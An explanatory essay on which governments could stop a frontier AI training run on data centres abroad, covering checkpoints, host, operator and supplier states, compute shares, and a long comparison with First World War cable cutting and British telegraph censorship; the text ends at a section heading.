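# Who can halt an AI training run on computers in another country

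## What it takes to stop a training run, and who has power over a data centre

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights slightly at every step. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The most capable models of their time are called frontier models.

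Some developers, researchers and governments think a future training run could produce a model too dangerous to release, or even to finish training. But the chips may be outside the country that wants to stop the run. They may be owned by a company from another country and operated day to day by a different foreign company, and their spare parts may need an export licence (a government's permission to send controlled goods abroad) from yet another government. Which of these governments could stop the run, or withdraw the model afterwards, and how reliably? States faced much the same problem with submarine telegraph cables during the two world wars.

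### What a run needs, and what halting means

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations its chips perform. Leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that the American company OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. By mid-2026, the largest run known to the research group Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Epoch researcher estimated in Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Sites of that size draw as much power as a small city. The campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon provides computing for the AI developer Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost some $35 billion.

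Epoch AI argues that developers have an economic reason to finish a training run within about nine months, so a government that learns of a run on its first day has less than a year to act. The time needed to train a model of any fixed size is shrinking quickly. By December 2025, one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

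A training run depends on more than chips and electricity. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the South Korean company Lablup, gives an unusually full record of one run between August and December 2025, on 504 Nvidia chips in 63 machines. The chips had to exchange results at every step, so one slow machine held up all the others. The engineers kept three machines as spares and needed them, logging 17 hardware failures and similar faults in 55 days. Five organisations monitored the cluster together, including a telecoms company, the developer, Nvidia's Korean arm and the supplier of the storage system. No single team could have traced a storage bottleneck that had never appeared in tests on two to four machines.

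Larger clusters break more often. Meta's run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78% of them to hardware. The Chinese company ByteDance detected more than 38,000 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, but kept training through most of them because its software constantly inspects the machines. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), this software finds a crashed network card in 30 seconds, where the standard software would wait about ten minutes. Because a run depends on repairs, a government that could keep repair crews and spare parts away would eventually stop it. But with spares in the building and a competent local crew, a cluster could probably keep running, with difficulty, for weeks.

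"Halting" can also mean several things. A government may want to stop the training itself, to stop the developer's own staff and software from using an existing model, finished or not, or only to have the model withdrawn from outside users. A company can obey a withdrawal order and still use the model in-house. If it has published the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

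### Why a halted run can resume

A chip that loses power loses whatever it holds in memory. Developers guard against this by saving checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. A checkpoint holds the model's weights and the optimizer state, a running record of how each weight has been changing. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that training cannot properly restart without the optimizer state. For a model with 70 billion weights, a checkpoint takes up about 840 gigabytes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

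Lablup detected 523 checkpoints in 55 days. For most of that time the cluster saved one about every 2.2 hours. Each save took 18 to 32 seconds, and each checkpoint was roughly 1.3 terabytes. Training stopped abnormally 23 times, losing about one hour of progress on average. Loading the last checkpoint and the data then took about half an hour. So a government that only cuts the power briefly disrupts the run roughly as much as a faulty chip does, and Meta's cluster had a similar interruption every three hours.

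The checkpoint can also be moved quickly. At 10 gigabits a second, 1.3 terabytes takes about 17 minutes to send anywhere in the world. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small training run, for a Tamil-language model, whose developers planned from the beginning to leave the machine behind. In October 2026 they rented one machine with eight chips. During training, a separate program copied checkpoints elsewhere, and the developers tested a half-trained version on other computers. After about 148 hours of training, the rented machine waited for confirmation that the last copy was safe, then shut itself down, so seizing it afterwards would not have taken the model from the developers.

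Resuming a frontier run is harder, because it needs another very large cluster. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that the top developers leave much of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres on which models train and run) unused. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 giant sites, counting those under construction, amount to only about 27% of deployed AI compute. But a developer would have to fit its software to the new machines, and the team in the Lablup record had trouble doing this even on its existing ones. One measure of throughput fell by more than a fifth as the team went from 16 machines to 60, and a data-loading fault once made start-up take over eight hours. Moving to an unfamiliar cluster would more likely take days or weeks than half an hour, even if the cluster's owner had no other customers.

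Developers can also spread a run across several clusters from the beginning. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple clusters, as did OpenAI with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If a run's clusters are in different countries, a government that shuts one down may slow the run without ending it.

For a halt to last, then, a government has to reach the saved copies, or else every cluster large enough to use them.

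### The points of control

A point of control is a party or place through which a government can make a run stop. The most obvious one is the data centre itself. Only the host state, where the data centre stands, can lawfully send people in. Its police can seize machines, its regulators can revoke permits, and it can have the grid disconnect the site. Host states may also have legal powers to make a company disclose data or alter its operations, as the Washington think tank Brookings points out in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Cutting the power stops the run, while seizing the storage also removes the checkpoints saved there, though any copies in another country remain out of the host's reach.

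An attacker can disable a data centre by force without any legal right to it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes caused structural damage and interrupted the power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Brookings observes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker does not need to hit the chips.

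The operator, the company that runs the data centre day to day, controls the logins, the network and the doors. A cloud company can lock out a customer abroad from its head office, so the operator's home state, where it has its headquarters, may well be able to stop a run in another country. The operator may also own the chips. If a separate owner leases them out, that owner's home state can order it to end the lease, but the owner may have nobody on site to enforce the order.

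The developer trains the model and normally holds the passwords and the copies of the weights. Its home state can order it to stop training on every cluster at once and to surrender or delete the weights, wherever they are. If the company obeys, no other government has such complete control. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. All of these companies are American, so for much of the frontier the developer, owner and operator have the same home state. The home states differ in places such as Abu Dhabi, where an Emirati company is building a cluster for OpenAI.

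A supplier state can forbid the sale or servicing of goods that the data centre needs. For advanced AI chips, the main supplier state is the United States. Taiwan also matters because a company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Refusing an export licence can limit a cluster's size or prevent it from being built. It does not immediately affect chips that are already installed, although some researchers have proposed chips that a supplier could disable remotely.

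Smuggling also weakens this control. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the total through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a middle estimate of about a third of China's total compute.

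### Claiming jurisdiction and being obeyed

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority over conduct, and two matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, on which a host state relies, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. The home states of the owner, operator and developer rely on this second principle. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the operator as a "hook" by which a government can reach into a data centre abroad.

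Both the United States and China already use company nationality to reach data abroad, through laws that compel their companies to hand over files wherever the files are. An order to shut down a customer's computing goes further, and the host state will notice its effect at once.

Several governments can claim authority over the same data centre. Suppose the operator's home state, where it has its headquarters and executives, orders it to lock out a customer, and the host state, where it has its machines and local staff, forbids it to do so. Richardson and colleagues write that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements, and they expect the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host states. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the AI industry, neither a headquarters nor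 a site is enough to establish that a government has control. They link companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. They link companies with headquarters in Vietnam to one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to count how often a data centre's operator would give a foreign government leverage over it. In 2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects, and turned to Google and industry databases where it returned nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project. Their list, which deliberately leaves out the United States, has 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries. They counted a company as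 an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there.

| Operator's home | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

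American companies run less than a fifth of the projects but about half by value, because they run the larger ones. Chinese operators account for 5% of the value, or 1% if projects in China are excluded. All the AI projects whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs, so export controls affect even the sites with no American operator.

The main reason for caution is that more than half of the projects, with over a third of the value, have no known operator (last row), perhaps because many projects were still only planned. The American share of value is about 48% if the unknown operators are mostly local companies, but closer to 75% if they resemble the known ones.

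Investment is also only a rough measure of compute. Construction costs differ between countries, large buyers get discounts, and many projects had no published value. A dollar spent on an ordinary cloud site buys far fewer AI chips than a dollar spent on an AI cluster. The search question may have biased the sample, since it specified "sovereign" projects and could have missed ordinary commercial sites, many of them American. The figures are also old for this industry. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, nearly twice the value of everything in the dataset.

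The definition of an operator covers both the company that runs the building and the company that runs the cloud service inside it. The building company can cut the power, while the cloud company can see whose job is running and stop that job alone.

Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim on either ground. They started with a market estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives about 76%. Using the AI share of 56% instead of 48% gives about 80%. These figures estimate possible claims and are little guide to how many of them a foreign host would let an operator obey.

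### Where the compute is

The 54% covers data centres in general, and AI chips are more concentrated. Epoch AI's latest estimate, published on 27 October 2026 and based on customs records, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the estimate, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives the American share as 78% for the first half of 2026. It also says that China has about 18% of the chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Replacing 54% with 72% would raise the American reach over AI compute from 80% to about 88%, though this calculation combines a 2026 figure with a 2024 count of operators.

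Counting by owner gives a similar result. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, some of it abroad, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

Most other governments have real power over the data centres in their territory, but those data centres hold very little of the computing power used for AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no publicly known major concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea, and all the big reported sites in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle. If a frontier training run worried the Italian government, Italy would almost certainly have to rely on someone else to stop it.

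### Telegraph cables as a comparison

Governments were in a similar position with international submarine telegraph cables. The first joined England and France in 1850, and a lasting line crossed the Atlantic in 1866. A cable came ashore at a station in one state, but a company from a second state might own it, another company's clerks might operate it, and the messages might belong to merchants and embassies of countries that had no part in the cable. Each of these connections gave some government some power over the cable.

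*Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026), which compiles a record of every known international submarine cable since 1850, estimates that more than half of international telegraph traffic passed through British-controlled lines. The paper distinguishes between cutting a cable, shutting a rival out of it and reading the traffic it carries. For a data centre, the counterparts are wrecking or unplugging it, refusing it chips or cloud service, and copying the model's weights.

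A training run differs from a telegraph cable in some important ways. A cable carries messages between two places, so the state at either end can stop them. It stores nothing, and when someone cuts it, the messages wait or take another route. A run happens in one place or a few, and its progress survives in the checkpoints, so a developer who loses a cluster can move the whole process to another. Training is much less tied to location than serving users, as Brookings notes, because nobody is waiting for a quick reply.

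The harm from losing a cable or a cluster depends on whether others can replace it. In a model of today's internet, Porcellacchia and colleagues found that losing any single cable causes almost no disruption, because operators reroute the traffic, while cutting 15 cables in the English Channel or off the American east coast would disrupt 20 to 25% of the world's data flows. There are far fewer frontier clusters than cables, and most are already in use, so losing one should hurt a developer more than losing one line hurts a telegraph company.

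Once a training run has produced a model's weights, closing the data centre comes too late, because a copy of the weights works as well as the original. Copying also makes access to a data centre matter more than access to a telegraph cable did. A host state that copied the weights could run the whole model, whereas a state that read a telegram at its own cable station learned only that message.

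Finally, most of a cable's length lies on the open seabed, where any ship can drag an anchor across it and no single state has the right to keep other ships away. A cluster is inside a country's borders, so an outsider who wants to break it has to attack that country, as Iran did, and bear the consequences.

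## Cutting cables by force, 1914 to 1918

Britain and Germany had each planned before 1914 to cut the other's cables, and each tried as soon as the war began. Germany lost its direct lines to the world outside Europe almost at once and never got them back, while Britain lost a few lines for days or weeks at a time. Both sides used much the same tools, a hook on a rope and a saw or shears, so what happened after a cut must explain most of the difference in their losses.

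### The plan of 1911

The British plan came from the Committee of Imperial Defence, which Prime Minister Arthur Balfour had set up in 1902 to coordinate military strategy. The committee's sub-committee on cables signed its report, *Submarine cable communications in time of war*, on 11 December 1911.

Cutting Germany's cables would force it to send messages over British-controlled lines, where British staff could read them, or by radio, where anyone in range could pick them up, according to the Naval Submarine League's *German Special Submarine Operations During WW I*. *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare* (Fairclough, 2020) explains that British planners also hoped to stop Berlin from commanding its forces overseas, winning allies and raising money abroad. The Post Office, which ran the state's own cable ships, agreed with the Navy to cut five German cables in the English Channel.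 The army took on the defence of British cable landing sites. The Eastern Telegraph group, a private company that ran many of the empire's lines, agreed to store spare cable and station repair ships around the world.

Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One* reports that the planners also worked out how many cables an enemy would have to cut to isolate parts of the empire. Because messages could take other routes, the totals were 49 for Britain, 15 for Canada and 5 for South Africa. These figures are for complete isolation, and don't show how much messages would slow down if thirty of Britain's 49 cables were cut. By 1917, slow messages were the Allies' actual problem.

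The short cables to the European mainland worried the sub-committee more. A later paper for the committee, *Telegraph Communications in Time of War*, reprints the sub-committee's advice to prepare radio stations as an emergency reserve, including one near Peterhead in Scotland. That station would reach Norway, and British messages could go on from there to Russia, out of Germany's reach. The committee's secretary was less sure of Sweden, which could lawfully refuse to carry either side's messages even if it was neutral, as the Dutch East Indies had done during the Russo-Japanese War.

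Members of Parliament raised a different fear the day after the sub-committee signed. Hansard's *Atlantic cable* (1911) records two of them asking the Postmaster-General about the Atlantic cables, because an American company had taken control of the system. He answered that thirteen cables ran from the United Kingdom to North America. Britain was the host state at one end, and the United States was the operator's home state. The members assumed that the operator's home state would have the upper hand in a war, but when war came, the British government put censors into cable offices in Britain and across the empire.

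Britain entered the war with far more submarine cable than any other country. *Threatened Cables*, a newspaper tally from August 1914, gives Britain 160,000 miles, the United States 50,000, France 25,000, Denmark 11,000 and Germany 10,000. The printed world total of 208,000 miles must be a misprint, because the tally's figures add up to 268,000. That makes Britain's share about 60% and Germany's under 4%. The German figure is probably too low, since the Allies captured about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable during the war, according to *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, an Encyclopedia Britannica article from just after the war. Even so, Germany had well under a tenth of the total.

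Bruton adds that Britain and its companies owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables. Such equipment was scarce. The world had 49 cable ships in 1921, and at one point during the war the British Post Office was using nearly every available ship.

### The *Alert*

Britain went to war at 11 p.m. on 4 August 1914. Just after midnight, a coded telegram reached Superintendent Bourdeaux in Dover, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. At 01:52 he sailed on the *Alert*, a Post Office paddle steamer built in 1871 for repair work in coastal waters. The crew did not know the purpose of the trip. The Navy could spare no escort, so any German warship in the Channel could have sunk or captured them.

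Five cables ran through the Channel from Germany to France, Spain and the Azores, where they connected with lines to the rest of the world. At 03:15 the crew of the *Alert* lowered a grapnel and dragged it along the seabed. When it caught a cable, they winched the cable up to the deck and cut it. They cut the cable to Spain first and had cut four by the end of the night. The weather then worsened, and they lost many of their grapnels on the fifth cable. As they were finishing it, a group of French destroyers came up, and their crews cheered when they learned what the *Alert* was doing.

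Archive records show that the *Alert* cut the cables, but many later accounts name the wrong ship. The historian Barbara Tuchman credited the *Telconia*, relying on an interview with a retired naval officer decades after the event, and other writers repeated it. The Encyclopedia Britannica article says a British cruiser cut them within four hours of the declaration of war. According to Bourdeaux's times, his crew had not yet lowered the first grapnel four hours after the declaration. The ship's identity matters because the *Alert* belonged to the state and the *Telconia* to a private company, so the government needed no company's consent for its first attack on the enemy's communications. It used an old repair ship with a civilian crew.

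### What else Britain cut, and what it missed

In the following weeks the British cut six more cables, which ran between Germany and Britain. That made eleven, while Britain's planners thought an enemy would have to cut 49 to isolate Britain. On 12 August a British warship shelled the cable station on Yap, a Pacific island where German cables from Shanghai, the Dutch East Indies and the American island of Guam met. British forces set out to capture or destroy the radio stations in Germany's African colonies, and by May 1915 Germany had effectively lost its network there.

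Other German cables came ashore in neutral countries, and Britain asked those governments to close them. Fairclough writes that the United States and Liberia acted against German facilities on their soil, but Spain, Portugal and Brazil did not. The British then cut the cables themselves. In November 1914 the Navy cut a line near the Azores that carried traffic between Tenerife and Monrovia, the Liberian capital, and in September 1915 the cable ship *Transmitter* cut the German line to Brazil off Monrovia. Fairclough places the severed cables within Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian territory, but the two cuts for which the Naval Submarine League gives dates were at sea, so the British may not have had to land on neutral soil to make them.

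Cutting a cable leaves most of it intact, so the Allies reused the German ones. Between July 1915 and February 1916 the crew of the cable ship *Dacia* picked up nearly 450 nautical miles of the line from Borkum, a German island, to Tenerife, and relaid it to connect Brest in France with Casablanca. They then reused 800 nautical miles of the Tenerife–Monrovia cable to extend the link to Dakar. In March 1917 the Allies cut both German transatlantic cables again, a little over 600 nautical miles from New York. A British Post Office ship diverted one to Halifax, Nova Scotia, where it was in use by July, and France diverted the other to Brest. The two lines had carried 826,000 messages between Germany and the United States in 1913, so American businesses also lost out. After the war, American negotiators objected to the diversions, pointing out that the United States had already joined the Allies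 when Britain and France completed them.

Germany could still send messages abroad. Its radio station at Nauen, near Berlin, was the only one in Europet in 1914 that could reach North America, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. It sent news at least twice a day to a German-built station at Sayville, on Long Island. Neutral Sweden sent German diplomatic messages along with its own. For a time the United States also let German diplomats use its own line, which is how the British read the Zimmermann telegram of 1917.

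In 1916 Germany tried to build high-powered transmitters in Argentina, China and Mexico. It planned to link them with Nauen and use smaller stations to extend coverage across Asia and the Americas. British and Japanese diplomats blocked the Chinese station, and Argentina had the German station on its territory dismantled. Mexico refused to act, so a Royal Navy captain sabotaged the new station in Mexico City by destroying the vacuum tubes that amplified the signal from Nauen. Germany never lost all contact overseas, but it lost most of its capacity to communicate and almost all of its privacy.

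### The law

The law did little to prevent this. The Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables of 1884 makes it a punishable offence to break a cable deliberately or by culpable negligence, but Article 15 leaves belligerents entirely free to act. Article 54 of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare covers only cables that connect occupied territory with neutral territory. An occupying army may seize or destroy these only in cases of absolute necessity, and must restore them and pay compensation when peace comes. Britain was not occupying Germany when the *Alert* sailed, so the Hague rule did not apply to the Channel cables.

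The best guide for neutral-owned cables at sea was the Spanish-American War of 1898, which War on the Rocks' *Silencing the Enemy* describes from participants' accounts. After defeating the Spanish squadron at Manila, the American commodore George Dewey asked the Spanish governor for the use of the cable to Hong Kong. The governor refused, so Dewey ordered a ship to find the cable and cut it. This also cut off Dewey, who then had to send a vessel some 600 nautical miles to Hong Kong whenever he wanted to report to Washington.

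Cutting cables in the Caribbean was slow and dangerous. On 11 May, boat crews from two American warships went close to the shore at Cienfuegos, Cuba, to cut the cables linking the west of the island to the east. Thirty men had to lift the first cable onto the boats, and sawing through it took more than half an hour. They cut a second cable but left a third, smaller one because they were under heavy rifle fire from Spanish troops. Elsewhere, two ships dragged fourteen times for the cables between Santiago and Cienfuegos but never raised them.

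Several of the cables the Americans cut belonged to British and French companies. The British government accepted that a belligerent had the right to do this. According to War on the Rocks, Britain wanted the same right for itself in a later war, so the cable owners got little help from their home state. By 1914, a company's nationality hardly protected its cable if an enemy was using it.

### Two island stations

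The German navy could not challenge the British fleet in the Atlantic, but in 1914 it still had cruisers in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, where long British cables came ashore at small, undefended islands. On 7 September (8 September in New Zealand) the cruiser *Nürnberg* approached Fanning Island under a French flag. The island was the relay point on the Pacific cable, which ran from Canada through Fanning and Suva, in Fiji, to New Zealand and Australia.

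*The Pacific Cable*, in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*, gives the staff's account. Armed sailors took the operators prisoner, smashed the instruments and blew up the cables with dynamite. They also blew up the lighting plant and brought down the flagstaff, apparently mistaking it for part of a radio. They shook hands with the staff and left, then came back, evidently having learned from office documents that the staff had buried the spare instruments. They forced the staff to hand these over, along with £750 in gold.

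Even so, the staff temporarily repaired the Suva cable and reported the raid on 23 September. The sailors had cut the Canadian cable in deep water, where the staff could not repair it. A repair ship, the *Iris*, left Auckland on 7 October with new instruments and materials for temporary buildings, reached Fanning on 26 October and waited four days for the sea to calm. The line to Canada reopened on 6 November. Newspapers held back the news for more than a week at the Post Office's request, so that German cruisers could not find the *Iris* on its way home.

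In the meantime, New Zealand sent its messages through Australia over the Eastern company's cables. An official New Zealand paper, *Interruption of Pacific Cable*, preserves the telegrams about this arrangement. By 11 September, three days after a German cruiser had wrecked one of the empire's main lines, the telegrams were mostly about money. Two of the empire's governments were arguing over the rate, and the New Zealand prime minister wanted to know why the public might have to pay 3s. 4d. a word for a message to England instead of 3s.

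The second raid went worse for Germany. On 9 November the cruiser *Emden* sent about fifty men ashore on Direction Island, in the Cocos Islands, where cables from Mauritius, Perth and Batavia (now Jakarta) met. The officer in charge, Hellmuth von Mücke, believed that this was the last wholly British link between Australia and Britain and expected a fight, but he met no resistance. The government had refused the station's request for protection. Before the landing party reached them, the staff had sent a distress call by radio and warned neighbouring stations by cable.

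The sailors brought down the radio mast, wrecked the instrument rooms with axes and blew up the store of spare cable. Cutting the cables, by hand from small boats, was harder. A resident's letter, printed in the *Lyttelton Times* as *Emden's Last Raid*, describes the staff watching with amusement as the Germans cut a dummy cable laid to fool them. Von Mücke thought he had cut two of the three lines, but he had cut the one to Perth and the dummy.

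By then the Australian cruiser *Sydney*, which had been escorting a troop convoy nearby, was on its way. Its guns drove the *Emden*, the German ship that had done most to threaten trade in the Indian Ocean, onto a reef before noon. On 12 November the cable company reported full restoration, according to *The Men's Capture*, in the *New Zealand Herald*. The company had reason to reassure its customers, and the repair ship *Patrol* did not arrive until the 16th, so the Perth cable may have been working on a makeshift join. But repairs certainly began early. A photograph at the Australian War Memorial, from about 11 November, shows a lifeboat supporting the two cut ends.

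### Russia and the submarines

Germany did isolate Russia, whose cables to its allies ran through the Baltic and the Black Sea, where the German navy was strong. In the autumn of 1914 German warships cut the Danish company's cable to Russia at Libau and St Petersburg, and the *Goeben* cut the line from Sevastopol to Varna, in Bulgaria. This left Russia with no direct cable to Britain or France when it was supposed to be coordinating its offensives with theirs. The sub-committee of 1911 had foreseen something like this when it asked for a radio station at Peterhead.

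Britain responded in 1915 by laying a new cable from Peterhead to Alexandrovsk, on Russia's Arctic coast. The cable ship *Colonia* first made a decoy voyage in another direction. The crew then laid the cable during the polar night, in waters where German submarines were hunting. Russia regained a direct line to London because its ally Britain had the ships and cable to lay one.

With its surface ships confined to home waters, Germany turned to submarines to cut cables. From 1915, according to the Naval Submarine League, crews in the North Sea and the Adriatic trailed a grapnel on a wire rope a little above the seabed, in water up to about 240 feet deep, and watched a strain gauge to see when it caught something. Navigation was imprecise, and a crew often could not tell whether it had cut a cable, damaged it or pushed it along the bottom. On a practice run near the naval base at Pola, one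 submarine cut a cable belonging to Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally.

The German Admiralty wanted to cut distant cables with very large submarines, most of them designed as cargo vessels to get through the blockade. The staff of the High Seas Fleet objected that cable work was too difficult and would draw the boats away from sinking merchant ships. The Admiralty got its way, and in February 1917 one of the submarines cut cables between Britain, Portugal, Gibraltar and the Azores. A wider campaign ran from January to September 1918 off Spain, Portugal, West Africa and the United States.

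At 12:35 p.m. on 28 May 1918, the cable from New York to Canso, in Nova Scotia, stopped working. About three hours later, the cable from New York to Colón, in Panama, began to fail. The breaks were 28 miles apart, both some 60 miles from the entrance to New York harbour. The Navy Department's *German Submarine Activities on the Atlantic Coast of the United States* (1920) reports that repair crews found the armour wires cut about halfway through, then wrenched apart. The engineers ruled out a ship's anchor. The German submarine U-151 had sunk ships off Virginia three days earlier and sank more off New Jersey on 2 June, so it could have been there. The Naval Submarine League treats its guilt as settled. The Navy Department thought it only probable, partly because the captain of the repair ship doubted that a submarine could work there unseen for hours in daylight.

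Before the United States entered the war, American officials wondered why Germany left the Atlantic cables alone. They concluded that Germany was probably using them to send messages through friendly diplomats and in innocent-looking telegrams that got past the British censors, so cutting the cables would have cut off Germany too.

### Why the British lines came back

| Attack | Line broken | Time until it worked again |
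|---|---|---|
| British, English Channel, August 1914 | Five German cables | Not again under German control |
| German, Fanning Island, September 1914 | Fanning to Suva | 15 days |
| German, Fanning Island, September 1914 | Fanning to Canada | 59 days |
| German, Cocos Islands, November 1914 | Cocos to Perth | 3 days, by the company's account |
| Probably German, off New York, May 1918 | New York to Colón | 28 days |
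| Probably German, off New York, May 1918 | New York to Canso | 37 days |

Because there were spare routes, nobody in London or Wellington panicked while a line was down. To repair the line, Britain needed spare cable, instruments in store, ships that could lift a cable from deep water, and a navy that let those ships go where they had to. Germany had its own cable ships and trained engineers, but it could not send them into the Atlantic, or even the Channel, to mend what the *Alert* had cut, because the British fleet would have caught them. Germany's cables stayed out of use for four years mainly because the British navy continued to control those waters.

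The repair fleet was the weak point in the British system. A cable ship at work is an easy target because it is almost stationary, with its gear fast to the seabed. The world's telegraph companies and governments lost four cable ships in the war, including the British Post Office's *Monarch*, which struck a mine. Repairs slowed, and on 7 February 1917, before Germany had begun its attacks on distant cables, the British Post Office counted 17 cables between Europe and North America, including the two German ones. Seven were out of action and three were faulty, according to War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*. The Encyclopedia Britannica article attributes the failures to years of wear, too few ships and the danger of sending them out. The threat to repair crews had probably done more harm than deliberate cable cutting. The Naval Submarine League cites the historian Jonathan Winkler's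 view that Germany would have achieved more by hunting cable ships, though by 1918 the Admiralty was regularly giving them escorts.

By 1918 the Allies also had radio as a reserve. American stations could send about 30,000 words a day to Europe, and European stations could send 25,000 back. This was roughly a sixth of what the surviving cables, in poor condition, could carry in early 1917, which was about 1.2 million words a week each way. The Navy Department judged radio sufficient for important official messages even if Germany had cut every Atlantic cable, though private telegrams would have had to wait.

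An attacker could shut down a cable system only if it could reach nearly all of the lines and keep repair ships away for as long as needed. Britain could do both to Germany. Germany could reach nearly all of Russia's lines until Britain laid a new one beyond German reach. Germany could neither reach enough of Britain's lines nor keep repair ships away from them, so its raids caused only days or weeks of disruption. Similarly, a strike on a data centre, like Iran's in 2026, only delays a developer who can repair the site or resume training elsewhere.

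## Neutral messages through British stations, and the American response

After August 1914, a merchant in New York who wanted to telegraph Copenhagen, Rotterdam or Zurich usually had to send the message through a British station. Britain had closed Germany's lines and could have closed these too, but it kept them open and put censors in the stations. The censors read the messages, held back those that might help Germany and passed on the rest.

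### What the censors did

The British government announced its restrictions on 3 August, the day before it declared war. A New Zealand notice published the next day, *Censorship of Cable Messages*, told senders that London would not accept private messages containing code or cipher. Cable companies charged by the word, so firms had long used codebooks in which one word could stand for a whole sentence. The ban made their telegrams longer and more expensive.

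British censors also required messages to identify their sender and recipient. Western Union, the American telegraph company, complained that the rules on addresses and signatures had cut its capacity by half, according to the State Department's *List of papers by topics, incoming papers chronologically under date of receipt*. The American ambassador in London, Walter Hines Page, raised the complaint with Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary. Page (1914) forwarded Grey's refusal in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*. Grey said a censor had to be able to tell at a glance who had sent a message and who would receive it, though well-known firms could leave out the full details.

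On 8 August an MP asked the Home Secretary to send the cable companies enough censors to prevent delays on messages to the United States, adding that nobody would object to the censorship itself (UK Parliament, 1914). According to the British ambassador in Washington, Spring Rice (1914), the censors were handling about 50,000 commercial telegrams a day by December and had stopped or delayed only a small number, mostly because they suspected that an innocent-looking message hid military or political news.

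The censors did not tell senders when they stopped a telegram. A sender who had paid for a message was left waiting for a reply from someone who had never received it, and the cable company was not allowed to inquire. In December 1914 Page asked the chief censor to notify senders. The censor replied that this would prevent him from finding out whether a suspected man was using a concealed code. Page then asked to see the stopped telegrams, and the censor told him that would be illegal.

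### The legal hold

Private companies ran cables through British territory on terms that let the government take possession and control of the lines in an emergency. A colonial governor used such a power in 1898, when a Spanish warship put into Barbados during Spain's war with the United States. He imposed censorship under the local act that governed the cable company. In August 1914 the government took control of cable and wireless services by proclamation.

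It made no difference that Western Union was American. Early in 1915 the company proposed a looser arrangement for messages to neutral countries, in which Britain would rely on French censors to stop anything objectionable that came through France. Page passed on the proposal, and the British censors answered that they would decide such questions without considering the views of a private cable company. They meant to keep "complete control" over trade telegrams to and from the neutral countries next to Germany.

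Britain told neutral governments that international agreements gave it the right to censor their citizens' telegrams. It probably meant the International Telegraph Convention of 1875, in which governments kept the power to stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state and to suspend the service altogether. The United States had never joined that convention, but American officials were in a weak position to object. On 11 August 1914 the State Department had advised one of its consuls that a belligerent could cut submarine cables anywhere outside neutral waters. In January 1915 British officials reminded Page that they owned or controlled the cables to Denmark, so they could stop every telegram or cut the lines, as the United States had done in 1898. He reported that they regarded their cables as "one weapon" in the war.

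Fairclough writes that Britain's only legislation on interception in 1914 concerned the post and dated back to a proclamation of 1663. Parliament did not legislate for cable and radio interception until after the war.

### From telegrams to blacklists

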